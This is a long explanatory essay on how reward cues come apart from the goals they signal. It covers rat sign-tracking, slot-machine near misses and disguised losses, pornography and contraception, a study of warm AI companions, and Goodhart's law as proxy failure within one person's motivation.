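The same model explains how one rat could be either a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker. When the gaps between trials are short, the rat has less time to visit the empty food site, so the site keeps a higher stored value. A rat guided entirely by stored values may then go to the food site and look like a goal-tracker. Cinotti and colleagues report that rats did more goal-tracking in an experiment with shorter gaps, as earlier work with the model had predicted.

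### When the lever does lose its pull

Other laboratories have found that devaluing the food does reduce sign-tracking, so a lever's attraction can depend on how much the rat wants the food. Derman, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Sign-tracking is an expectancy-mediated behavior that relies on prediction error mechanisms*, found that rats approached the lever less after illness had put them off the food. These rats had trained for a total of 24 sessions with two levers, each paired with its own reward.

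*Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner* (Amaya, Stott and Smith, 2020) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers suspected that a rat made ill in one place might not expect to be ill in another. In their first experiment, 16 rats learned that one lever signalled food pellets and another did not. Half of the rats then got pellets followed by lithium chloride to make them ill, twice in a transport box and afterwards in the test cage. When these rats moved from the box to the test cage, they ate more pellets than they had the day before, as if they did not expect the pellets to make them ill there. After further illness in the test cage, they refused the pellets there too, and they pressed the lever much less than rats that had received harmless injections. Their pressing fell even in a test without food.

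Amaya and colleagues tested whether the drop occurred because the rats had come to dislike the cage. They gave another group the same injections without pellets, and found that illness in the cage could not account for it. When they compared illness inside and outside the test cage, lever pressing stayed high unless the aversion carried over to the cage.

Morrison's rats had been ill in their home cages, so they may still have expected good sugar in the test cage. The drinking test wouldn't have revealed this, because it also took place in the home cages. But location can't fully explain the result, since the same illness did affect her goal-trackers. The likeliest explanation is that sign-tracking is less sensitive to the reward's value than goal-tracking, so reducing it takes a stronger method or one applied in the test cage. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens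 Encode Different Aspects* supports this. After four or five bouts of illness in the test cage, rats greatly reduced both behaviours, in contrast to some of the same laboratory's earlier results. According to the paper, weaker methods, such as feeding rats until they are full or making them ill elsewhere, are enough to affect goal-tracking.

The amount of training also matters. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) found that sign-trackers approached the lever less when full only after extended training. This contradicts the common assumption that long practice turns behaviour into a habit that no longer depends on its results. However, illness did not reduce their approach to the lever even after extended training.

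Amaya's results are a problem for the simple two-system model. Pairing pellets with illness gives a rat no new experience of the lever, so the lever's stored value should not change, and a rat guided by that value should keep pressing regardless of where it was made ill. Amaya's rats pressed much less. Either they were planning more than their interest in the lever suggested, or rats work out each time how attractive the lever is from what they expect, as the salt experiment also suggests.

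For gamblers, the analogous difference would be between learning away from the machine that gambling loses money and learning it while playing. Someone who reads a bank statement at home and resolves to stop may find that the resolution has little effect on the casino floor. The rat experiments make this plausible but don't establish it, since a person can also remember the bank statement in the casino.

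### Sign-tracking in people

In people, researchers mostly measure sign-tracking by where someone looks. Heck and colleagues describe a task in which a picture at the top of a screen signals a coin that will appear elsewhere, and people who look longer at the picture count as sign-trackers. In another task, people search for a target more slowly when a distracting item signals a high reward than when it signals a low one. Cues with uncertain rewards also distract people more, even when this harms their performance.

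A glance takes much less effort than walking across a cage. Looking at an uncertain cue can also be sensible, because there is more to learn about it. The search task also has no direct equivalent of goal-tracking, so it can show that a cue distracts people but not that they prefer it to the reward.

Schettino, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022), in *From skinner box to daily life*, studied responses to cues and rewards outside the laboratory. For two days, 76 healthy young adults rated everyday pleasures such as coffee, cigarettes, junk food and social media. Just before each one, they rated how much its cues, such as the bubbling of the coffee machine, attracted them, and during or after it they rated the reward. On average, people rated cues and rewards about the same, but the gap between the two ratings varied with their scores for impulsivity, compulsive habits, problem drinking and heavy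 internet use. The researchers had chosen these measures because similar traits go with sign-tracking in rats.

These results are limited because the questions measured wanting for the cue but liking for the reward. People rated how much the noise or smell of the coffee attracted them, and how much they were enjoying the coffee itself. A person who rated the cue higher may not have wanted the smell more than the coffee; they may have wanted both and then found the coffee disappointing. The smell is also part of what people enjoy in coffee, whereas a lever is not part of a food pellet.

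Researchers have found that reward cues capture people's attention and that some people react to them more than others. It is less clear that people divide into stable types, or that someone who watches a cue wants it more than the thing it signals. On a slot machine, wanting the cue is especially hard to distinguish from wanting the reward, because the reels and the winnings appear on the same screen.

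### Random payouts

Each spin of a slot machine has the same chance of paying, whatever came before. This uncertainty seems to make cues more attractive. According to Heck and colleagues, rats respond more strongly to a cue that only sometimes leads to food than to one that always does, and the effect can last after the uncertainty ends. One explanation is that the animal never finishes learning about an unreliable cue, so its dopamine stays high. Another is that animals evolved to investigate what they can't yet predict.

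The prediction-error formula shows why a win doesn't become routine. Suppose that a spin pays 10 credits 9% of the time. A player who knows this expects 0.9 credits per spin, so a win gives an error of 9.1 and a loss an error of −0.9. Over many spins these average out to zero, so she has nothing left to learn, but each win is still a surprise. If the machine paid 0.9 credits on every spin, the payout would soon stop surprising her.

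Random payouts also make it hard to know when to stop. On this machine, any 30 spins in a row have about a 6% chance of all losing, so a player who has such a run can't be sure that anything is wrong. If the machine normally paid on every spin, she would know after a single loss. People and animals should therefore persist for longer when random rewards end, even if they care only about the reward. A gambler who keeps playing through a long losing run may be responding to the lights, but her persistence alone is weak evidence that she is.

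### Near misses and disguised losses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries followed by a lemon. In darts, a throw just outside the bullseye is rightly encouraging, because someone who gets close will probably hit it sooner. But on a slot machine, two cherries don't affect the next spin.

They do matter to the current spin while the last reel is still turning. Imagine three reels that each show a cherry one time in ten, and a prize of 800 credits for three cherries. The value of the spin changes as the reels stop:

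| Moment | Chance of winning | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reel stops | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 |
| After one cherry | 1 in 100 | 8 |
| After two cherries | 1 in 10 | 80 |
| After the lemon | 0 | 0 |

The second cherry is a genuine cue to a win and brings a positive prediction error of 72, and the lemon then brings a negative one of 80. A player could therefore feel a strong pull and then a sharp disappointment within two seconds. This fits the finding that people are generally frustrated by near misses but more motivated to keep playing after them, which *Autonomic responses during Gambling* attributes to several teams, including Clark and colleagues. If so, near misses raise wanting without being liked. *Gambling and virtual reality* adds that near misses activate some of the same brain areas as winning money. That activity could reflect the moment before the last reel stops,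 so it doesn't show that players value the near miss itself. Players may also misremember how often they won. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, cites two studies in which people reported more wins when they had seen near misses.

It is less certain whether near misses make people gamble for longer. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that they might, and many later writers treat it as settled. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* describes research in which people persisted more when near misses made up 30% of spins than when they made up 15% or 45%. The paper gives nearly the same reason for the lower persistence at 15% and at 45%, that near misses did not go with wins consistently enough, but it is unclear why this wouldn't also apply at 30%.

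Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the evidence, found it inconsistent and ran their own tests. If near misses are rewarding, animals that see them should keep responding for longer once the payouts stop. They compared near misses with losses that looked nothing like a win, first in pigeons and then in people, and found no such effect in either. Pigeons may not see two matching symbols as close to three, but that is a poor explanation for the result in people. The result doesn't contradict the reports of frustration and eagerness, because someone can feel a stronger urge to play for a few seconds without continuing for longer than other players.

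In a disguised loss, the player gets the cue of a win but loses credits. Many machines let people bet on several lines at once. Suppose a player bets 20 credits on each spin, and one line pays 8. She has lost 12, but the machine plays its winning sounds. Over 100 such spins, she might get 10 real wins that average 164 credits and 20 disguised losses that average 8. She has bet 2,000 credits and received 1,800. She has heard the winning sounds 30 times but come out ahead on only 10 spins. Researchers could test how far the sounds mislead people by switching them off for half the players and asking everyone how many spins had left them better off.

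### What the player might be after

These cues most obviously point to money. A player who wants only money may still choose a losing game, because she misjudges the odds or thinks a small chance of a fortune is worth the price. The rat experiments suggest a way to test whether players also want the cues themselves. Researchers could let people play until they were used to a machine, then announce that they could no longer cash in their winnings, and switch off the lights and sounds for half of them. People who wanted only money should stop in both groups. If people kept playing with the lights and sounds but stopped without them, they would be responding at least partly to the cues. Given the results with Amaya's rats, the researchers should make the announcement at the machine.

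Heck and colleagues' evolutionary explanation is based on information instead. An animal that investigates unreliable cues often learns something useful, such as which bushes have fruit. A slot machine also resolves an uncertainty every few seconds, but knowing the result doesn't help with the next spin. An experimenter can measure how much an animal values such information by seeing how much food it will give up to get it. Suppose a pigeon can choose between two keys. One leads to food 20% of the time, and a coloured light shows at once whether food is coming. The other leads to food 50% of the time, but its lights reveal nothing. A pigeon that preferred the first key would be giving up more than half its food for information it couldn't act on. However, it might want the colour that means food, which could have become attractive the way the lever does, rather than the information. If so,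 it should still prefer the first key when the experimenter removes the colour that means no food.

Near misses may appeal to people's interest in improving a skill. People practising a throw need to care about getting closer to the target, and a near miss on a slot machine looks like getting closer even though there is no skill to improve. Explaining that the reels are random should weaken this appeal if it rests on a belief, but perhaps not if it is more like a reflex.

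Relief is different, because a machine may actually supply it. Suppose a gambler tells an interviewer that she plays to keep playing, rather than to win, because her worries disappear while she does. She then values a win only because it pays for more time at the machine. If she is right, the machine provides what she wants, at a high price, and its flashing lights are a cue for something she actually gets.

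Her answer is good evidence of how playing seems to her, which measuring lever presses could not provide, but it can't show why she plays. Heck and colleagues argue that incentive salience works largely without awareness, so the machine's cues might draw her back and she might explain the feeling afterwards as a need for peace. She also can't easily tell whether relief first attracted her to gambling or whether she came to need it after her losses gave her more to worry about. People who agree to long interviews about gambling may also differ from those who gamble occasionally and lose little. A better test would offer her an equally absorbing free activity. Her account would be supported if she took it up and stopped gambling, but if it calmed her just as well and she still went back to the machine, relief would not be her only reason for playing.

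## Pornography, contraception and AI companions: choosing the cue while knowing the target is absent

People who watch pornography know that no partner is present, and couples who use contraception expect that no child will follow. A mistake about the facts therefore can't explain their choices, though it might explain those of a gambler who misjudges her odds or a mouse that has no label to read. Pornography removes both the partner and the descendants, while contraception removes only the descendants and leaves a real partner, the target that sexual cues used to signal.

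### Contraception and the desire for descendants

Contraception suggests that people don't want fitness above all, though a single use of it proves little. A couple who put off having a child until they can afford a larger home might raise more children to adulthood than a couple who have a baby every year. Better evidence comes from people who could comfortably support more children but choose to have only one or none. People also pass up easy ways of having descendants. Sperm banks in the United States pay their donors, whereas a man who wanted descendants above all would pay a sperm bank to take his donations.

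People who use contraception may still have a weak desire for fitness that other desires outweigh. Many of them want children at some point, but wanting children is different from wanting fitness. Adoptive parents raise a child without gaining a genetic descendant, and few people who long for a child would be content to have descendants through sperm donation and not raise them.

Each member of a couple using contraception could have an orgasm alone, with no risk of pregnancy. If they prefer to have sex with each other, they probably want more than the sensation, such as closeness or the other person's pleasure.

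Someone who chooses pornography has accepted a substitute for a partner, but this doesn't show that they want only the sensation, because pornography is easier to get. Suppose a man values sex with a partner at 10 and pornography at 3. Finding a partner tonight would take effort, money and a risk of rejection, which he counts as a total loss of 8, while pornography involves no such loss. He gains 3 from pornography and 2 from looking for a partner, so he stays at home, even though he values partnered sex more than three times as much. If he lived with a willing partner and the loss fell to 1, he would choose the partner.

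### What macaques pay for a picture

In *Monkeys Pay Per View* (2005), Deaner, Khera and Platt measured how much juice four male rhesus macaques would give up to see a picture. The monkeys were thirsty, since they earned about 80% of their daily fluid during the sessions. On each trial, a monkey chose between two squares on a screen by looking at one of them. One square brought juice, and the other brought juice and a brief picture of a familiar monkey's face, a familiar female's hindquarters or a plain grey square.

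The researchers varied the amount of juice by changing how long a valve stayed open, and looked for the amounts at which a monkey chose the two squares equally often. For example, if the monkey was indifferent between 155 milliseconds of juice alone and 145 milliseconds of juice with a picture, the picture was worth 10 milliseconds of juice to the monkey.

The monkeys gave up juice to see female hindquarters and the faces of high-status monkeys, but they needed extra juice to look at low-status faces. They valued the first two kinds of picture more than the third by about 10% of the average amount of juice, or 15 milliseconds of juice when the valve was open for 150 milliseconds. That difference is small, but Deaner and colleagues estimated that the monkeys would detect a difference of that size in juice alone about 70% of the time. The brightness, contrast, size and redness of the pictures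 did not explain the choices.

Deaner and colleagues think the male macaques gave up juice to get information. A male benefits from knowing which females are fertile and which males are powerful. This would explain why the monkeys did this for high-status faces, most of which were male, and why they did not generally value female faces more than male ones. Females seem to have similar interests. In *Visual preferences for sex and status in female rhesus macaques*, they chose to see high-status males' faces and the hindquarters of both sexes.

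Yet the males can't have learned much from the pictures. Each set contained only about 15 to 20 photographs and was used for 150 trials at a time, so the males saw the same ones repeatedly. They apparently valued a kind of sight that usually provides useful information, even when they had little left to learn from it. Similarly, mice came to prefer MDG although it gave them no energy.

The preference also varies between animals. In *The use of preferred social stimuli as rewards for rhesus macaques*, two of four males looked longest at pictures of female hindquarters, one at male faces and one at scrambled images. Looking time may not measure the same thing as the amount of juice a monkey will give up to see a picture, however. Deaner's monkeys gave up more juice for high-status faces than for low-status ones but looked at them for no longer. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making*,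 a review, suggests that looking time might reflect how pleasant a picture is, which would make it a measure of liking and the juice a measure of wanting. A simpler explanation for the faces is that macaques treat a direct stare as a threat and so may keep their looks short.

Nobody knows whether the monkeys understood that no female was there. Scientific American's *What Monkeys Can Teach Us about Advertising* describes a human version of the task, in which people could accept a smaller cash reward in exchange for a glimpse of a picture. Anyone who accepts the smaller sum knows they are getting only a picture.

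Even so, the appeal of a picture can depend on the viewer's chances of finding a real partner. *Sex ratio influences the motivational salience of facial attractiveness* used a key-pressing task to measure how strongly attractive faces motivated people. When the experimenters made competition for partners seem intense, faces of the opposite sex became more motivating, but faces of the viewer's own sex did not. Someone who wanted only to look at a face would have no obvious reason to respond this way. But the response could be automatic, and it doesn't show that anyone hoped to meet the person pictured.

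### Whether pornography replaces partnered sex

Many people use pornography while in a relationship, which suggests that it doesn't only fill in for a missing partner. Vasquez, Daspe and colleagues (2025), in *Are pornography use motivations related to behaviors toward the romantic partner?*, cite estimates that between 70.5% and 91.8% of men in heterosexual couples, and between 33.7% and 82.9% of women, have done so. *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* lists studies that link pornography use to more sexual partners and more casual sex. A strong sex drive would increase both pornography use and sex, so these links don't show that one leads to the other.

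Masturbation, which often accompanies pornography, is modestly linked to how often American adults have sex. Men tend to masturbate more if they have sex less often, while women tend to masturbate more if they have it more often. Both links depend on how content people are with the amount of sex they have.

Pornography may also offer variety that a partner can't. *The age of superstimuli*, a blog essay, calls it a modern superstimulus because there are millions of videos for every taste. Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to record their sexual activity for four weeks in *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*. Fifteen episodes of pornography use lasted more than 100 minutes, and the longest lasted 500. The longest episode of masturbation without pornography lasted 30 minutes, and the longest of intercourse lasted 90. Some people may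 therefore find the variety attractive in itself. However, most participants came from an online forum opposed to pornography, and nearly all scored as problem users on a questionnaire.

Many researchers have studied satisfaction, which is different from how much sex people have. *Pornography Consumption and Satisfaction* (Wright, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2017) combined 50 studies with more than 50,000 participants in total. Pornography use was associated with lower satisfaction with sex and relationships in one-off surveys, surveys repeated over time and experiments. In separate analyses of men and women, the result was significant only for men. Wright told PsyPost that dissatisfaction may partly lead to pornography use, but that the agreement between the three methods points to an overall negative effect on men. The experiments are the best evidence of cause, though a short experiment can't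 show the effects of years of use.

Studies that follow the same people over time support the idea that pornography use and sexual satisfaction influence each other. *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions* describes two surveys of Dutch adolescents. In one, with 1,052 participants, pornography use predicted lower sexual satisfaction later, and low satisfaction predicted more use. In the other, with 1,132, frequent use predicted lower satisfaction among boys, while less satisfied girls tended to increase their use.

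*Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* compared each person with themselves at three points in time, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same about a person, such as a strict upbringing. When a man's use rose, his partner tended to report less sexual satisfaction, but women's use showed no clear link. The method can't remove the influence of causes that change over the same period. If a couple start to argue, for example, the man may watch more pornography and his partner may enjoy sex less, without either change causing the other.

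Other explanations would also weaken the case against pornography. Kohut, Dobson and colleagues (2021), in *But What's Your Partner Up to?*, argue that some of the apparent harm may come from partners using different amounts of pornography. Henry and colleagues cite Perry's finding that the link between pornography and lower relationship satisfaction shrinks once researchers account for how often people masturbate. In *Effects of Pornography Use and Demographic Parameters on Sexual Response during Masturbation*, a survey of women in several countries, frequent users had no more difficulty than others during partnered sex.

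People's reasons for using pornography also make a difference. Vasquez and colleagues had 327 couples complete a short survey every evening for 35 days. People reported less anger and criticism towards their partners on days when they used pornography for sexual pleasure. On days when they used it to distract themselves from their feelings, they reported more anger and criticism, and less affection and attention. Vasquez and colleagues point out that diaries cannot establish cause, and a bad day at work could lead to both the pornography use and the bad temper.

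Many people clearly use pornography alongside partnered sex, and dissatisfaction seems to lead some to use more of it. Whether pornography replaces sex they would otherwise have had is less clear. To test this, researchers could ask randomly chosen users to give it up for several months and count how often they had sex or looked for a partner. Fernandez, Kuss and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms*, ran a randomised trial of this kind, but it lasted a week and studied withdrawal symptoms.

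### Compulsive use and moral disapproval

Some people say they keep watching pornography against their own wishes. The World Health Organization's manual of diseases, ICD-11, classes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, which covers problematic pornography use, as an impulse control disorder. Henry and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether it is an addiction. They also cite a survey of 42 countries that put problematic use at 3.2% to 16.6% of the population.

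If pornography use were an addiction, people might want it more while liking it less. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* reports that pattern in people with compulsive sexual behaviour, but its other results fit an addiction less well. A film that lowered people's mood reduced their craving for pornography, and abstaining from sex reduced withdrawal symptoms in the compulsive group.

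The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues emphasise a different cause of distress, moral disapproval. *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms* describes their model, in which some people are distressed because they can't control their pornography use, and others because they think it is wrong. Several studies have found that people who disapprove of pornography are more likely to call themselves addicted to it. According to *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*, some people may seek treatment for normal or even low levels of sexual behaviour. The diagnostic criteria therefore exclude people whose distress comes only from moral or religious concerns.

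Hotchkiss (2021), in *The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress*, studied 464 adults who had sought an online assessment for pornography addiction. Religious users spent less time watching pornography than non-religious users but scored higher for compulsivity. They may be less able to control themselves, or they may be more likely to see the same behaviour as a failure of control.

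Someone who says "I don't want to be watching this" may mean that they no longer enjoy it, that they can't stop, or that they think it is wrong. A person who enjoys pornography but thinks it is wrong has conflicting desires, and the enjoyment is as real as the disapproval.

### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that act as friends or partners. They supply signs of attention and affection, such as questions about the user's day. Between people, such signs often come from the target, someone who cares about you and will help when you need it.

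Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens when people receive these signs for a month. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, and adjusted its internal activity to make five versions. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship, while the warmest joked, expressed simulated emotion and claimed experiences of its own. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults at random to one version, and to either emotional or political topics. The participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Their ratings, on scales from 0 to 100, differed as follows:

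| | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 11 points higher in the first session, 4 by the twentieth | Fell for warm versions, rose for cold ones |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | The comparison did not change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10 points higher | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
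| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher at the end | Not measured along the way |

Enjoyment of the warm versions thus declined as attachment to them grew. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became sadder at the end of conversations while liking the AI less, although 45% became sadder while liking it more. They estimate that one more person joined the first group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate was one in 11 for emotional talks with a warm version compared with political talks with a cold one.

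The separation is less complete than these trends suggest. At the end, participants still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and a person can be sad to say goodbye without wanting to continue. When the study ended, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but on average people with warm versions were no more likely to do so than people with cold ones. The intention to seek AI companionship is a better measure of wanting, and it was higher after a month with a warm version. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm versions did not raise this intention a month later.

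The warm versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but by less as the weeks went on, and they had no detectable lasting effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The randomised comparison was between warm and cold AI, so it can't show how either compares with no AI. The participants also came from the general population, and very lonely people might be helped or harmed more.

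Using a companion for a while may also change what a person believes about it. Participants with warm versions rated the AI about 14 points closer to a friend than those with cold versions did, and they were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. Most still thought AI isn't truly conscious. But a person might start out believing that nobody is there and become less sure after a few months, which would make the later conversations a less clear case of knowingly choosing a substitute.

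### Satisfying part of a preference or quieting an urge

A substitute can give a person part of what they want, as a video call with a distant partner provides conversation but no touch. It can also quiet the urge without providing any of what they want, as a dummy calms a hungry baby. Craving falls in both cases, so a drop in craving doesn't show which has happened. A more revealing test would be to offer the person a harmless pill that removed the urge for the evening. Someone who used the substitute only to quiet the urge should be just as happy with the pill, while someone who was getting part of what they wanted would feel they had missed something.

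People who use the same product probably differ in whether they want the cue or the thing it stands for. According to Vasquez and colleagues, the most common reason for using pornography is sexual pleasure, and a person who wants only that may be fully satisfied. Others use it to relieve stress or because they are unhappy with their sex lives. In *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, a 20-year-old man says it left him unsatisfied "because I wasn't with someone". He seems to have wanted a partner, and pornography did little or nothing to satisfy that.

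The diaries Henry and colleagues collected also show mixed effects. After using pornography or masturbating, people who did not strongly disapprove of pornography tended to crave intercourse less, while those who did disapprove tended to crave it more. Because there were so few participants and the results varied between analyses, this is only a hint that the same substitute can reduce one person's desire for a partner and increase another's.

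An AI companion likewise gives someone who wants a pleasant ten-minute conversation what they asked for. It is harder to say whether it gives anything to someone who wants to be cared about, because that depends on whether they value signs of care even when nobody cares. Someone who feels less lonely after talking to it may ring their friends less often. This may be a reasonable trade if the companion provides part of what they want from friends, but not if it only quiets the urge to ring them without providing any of what they wanted.

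## Goodhart's law inside one person's motivation

Goodhart's law usually involves at least two parties, such as a school and the teachers it pays by exam marks. Someone who drinks more alcohol than they want to seems to be in a similar position, although nobody rewards them for drinking and no part of them is cheating. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the same process, which they call *proxy failure*, occurs in both cases. When a system pursues a goal by rewarding an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that pushes the proxy away from the goal. "Failure" here means only that the two diverge, even if only slightly.

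In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi offered a reward for each rat corpse and later for each tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the money. When the scheme ended, people released their rats, and the city had more rats than before.

### Regulators, goals, agents and proxies

John and colleagues describe every case with four terms. A *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback. The *goal* is the state the regulator works to establish, which can be a target such as energy but doesn't have to be. An *agent* is whatever the feedback acts on, and the *proxy* is an output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal.

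| | Hanoi | Schools | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Colonial government | Government | Brain circuits that rank possible actions |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Knowledge and skills | The person's fitness or wellbeing |
| Agents | People delivering tails | Teachers | Neural representations of actions and things |
| Proxy | Number of tails | Test scores | Dopamine signals and the connections they strengthen |

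A neural representation is a pattern of brain activity that stands for something, such as going for a run or going to the pub. On this account, representations compete for attention, time and energy. Dopamine strengthens the connections behind the representations that led to its release, so those representations win more often in future. This usually serves the person well, because bursts of dopamine tend to follow unexpected rewards. But a drug that directly raises dopamine strengthens the representations involved in taking it, whether or not it does the person any good. With repeated use the brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs more of the drug and other activities seem less worthwhile.

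John and colleagues give two conditions for a pressure towards failure. The regulator's feedback must depend on the proxy and have consequences for the agents. The system must also be complex enough to offer ways of producing the proxy at least partly independently of the goal. They expect more complex systems to contain more of these shortcuts, but call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing, and they offer no formal model of the whole process.

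Neither condition requires an agent to intend anything. The psychologist Bruce Burns questions this in a commentary published with the article. He compares proxies with mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut can mislead people when the news covers an event heavily, but it doesn't seem to get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because memory has no goals that conflict with those of the decision-making system, whereas Hanoi's residents wanted an income more than they wanted fewer rats.

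Addiction does seem to get worse with use, however, even though the representations involved have no goals either. This may be because each dose strengthens the connections that lead to the next one, whereas nothing similar reinforces the process that makes examples easy to recall. Burns notes that shortcuts usually lack this kind of feedback, so his comparison supports the first condition but not his own explanation, which relies on conflicting goals.

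### Ten units of effort

John and colleagues draw a diagram that sorts activities into those that produce only the goal, those that produce only the proxy, and those that produce both. They give no numbers, but an invented example shows how the pressure works. Suppose the goal is health, the proxy is immediate reward, and a person has ten units of effort to use.

| Activity | Reward per unit | Health per unit | Total from ten units |
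|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and eating fruit | 1 | 1 | 10 reward, 10 health |
| Dull exercises for a bad back | 0 | 2 | 0 reward, 20 health |
| Eating sweets, once they exist | 3 | 0 | 30 reward, 0 health |

If reward alone drives the person's choices, they spend all ten units of effort on fruit and get 10 units of reward and 10 of health. When sweets appear, they switch to those and get 30 of reward and 0 of health. They never do the exercises, so they were already missing out on health before sweets appeared. If sweets also took away 1 unit of health per unit of effort, the totals would be 30 of reward and −10 of health. The rat breeders did this kind of harm by adding to the number of rats.

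When a person follows reward alone, the size of the loss from switching to a more rewarding activity doesn't depend on how much more rewarding it is. If sweets gave 1.1 units of reward instead of 3, the person would still switch, giving up 10 units of health for 1 extra unit of reward. Even a slightly exaggerated cue can therefore do a lot of damage.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a more general model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The model describes a situation by a list of features, such as how much happiness and beauty there is, and the proxy tracks only some of them. Resources are limited, and moving them away from a feature the proxy leaves out always raises the proxy a little further. As someone maximises the proxy, every feature it leaves out therefore eventually falls to its lowest possible value.

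In Neth's example, the true value of a situation is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best possible situation has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss if they started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if they started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. So a person who pursues a proxy as hard as possible can still end up better off if they started out badly off. Neth's results also concern only the long run, and he points out that using a proxy may be fine if nobody pushes it too far.

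### Four ways for a proxy to mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together. Its examples involve wind speeds, exam scores and cobras, but each mechanism can also affect one person's choices.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because selecting for a high value of an imperfect measure also selects for luck. Suppose someone chooses a date by the appeal of a profile photo. How well the two would get on varies across profiles with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the photo adds an unrelated error that varies just as much. On average, the most appealing of 10 profiles will look about 2.2 points better than a typical one, but the date will be only 1.1 points better. The most appealing of 1,000 will look 4.6 points better, and the date will be 2.3 points better. The longer list therefore leads to a better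 date but also a bigger disappointment. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is the mildest of the four, since the most appealing profile is still the best bet.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure beyond its usual range and the measure stops tracking the goal. This is how imitations of good food mislead an animal. Similarly, a runner may learn that her times improve after the weeks that leave her most tired. That may hold between two and six hours of training a week, but if she concludes that fifteen hours must be better still, she is likely to get injured.

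In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the measure or its causes and so breaks the link between measure and goal. Feeling alert in the morning is a fair sign of having slept enough. But a person who drinks two strong coffees after four hours' sleep feels alert without being rested. A drug that raises dopamine similarly produces the brain's signal of value without the events that normally cause it.

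*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals, such as a slot machine designer who disguises losses with winning sounds to keep people playing.

Only adversarial Goodhart needs someone whose aims conflict with the person's. The runner and the coffee drinker mislead themselves, and the photos could mislead even if everyone had posted one at random. But a designer can make all of these problems worse by offering more profiles to choose from, more extreme products or easier ways to produce the feeling directly. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversarial agent works by causing or worsening one of the first three effects. Their definition of one adversarial type requires the agent to know how the person chooses. A company that keeps whichever version sells best may not know this, but its customers' choices would still lead it to much the same product.

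John and colleagues consider the causal and adversarial types functionally equivalent because they differ only in how the proxy becomes high. For the person affected, though, they differ in at least one practical way. The coffee drinker can stop for a few weeks and relearn what tiredness feels like. But if slot machine players learn to ignore the sounds and watch the credit counter, a designer can make the counter harder to read. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a *proxy treadmill* and argue that it tends to make signals larger and more complicated.

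### What limits the failure

Few people who like sweets pursue them at the expense of all health, and one reason is satiety. If the person in the invented case loses all interest in sweets after 4 units of effort and spends the other 6 on fruit, they get 18 units of reward and 6 of health, instead of 30 and none. Satiety only helps if the new activity causes it, and an empty cue may not. Saccharin, for instance, leaves an animal as short of energy as before. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, argues that the brain's system for valuing things evolved where resources were scarce. Animals in that environment could not pursue dopamine without end, so there was little selection pressure for a limit.

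People can also learn from consequences. Suppose that after each period of eating sweets, a person's expected reward falls a quarter of the way towards the sweets' true benefit of zero. It goes from 3 to 2.25, 1.69, 1.27 and then 0.95. After four periods the person goes back to fruit, having lost 40 units of health. Feedback from the gut does something like this for mice that are offered a sweetener. Drugs may not be corrected in this way. On the prediction-error account of dopamine, food stops causing a burst once an animal fully expects it, but a drug that releases dopamine by itself may cause one every time, so the expected reward wouldn't fall.

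Deliberate control is a further limit. John and colleagues note that most people consciously restrain their impulses to take drugs or indulge other bad habits every day. Neth considers a strategy of this kind, in which someone follows the best proxy they can find, stops when things start to get worse, and looks for a better one. The person doesn't have to measure everything they care about, but they have to notice whether life is getting better or worse, and why. Someone who has slept badly for a month may blame work when the cause is wine. The effects may also appear late, as with smoking.

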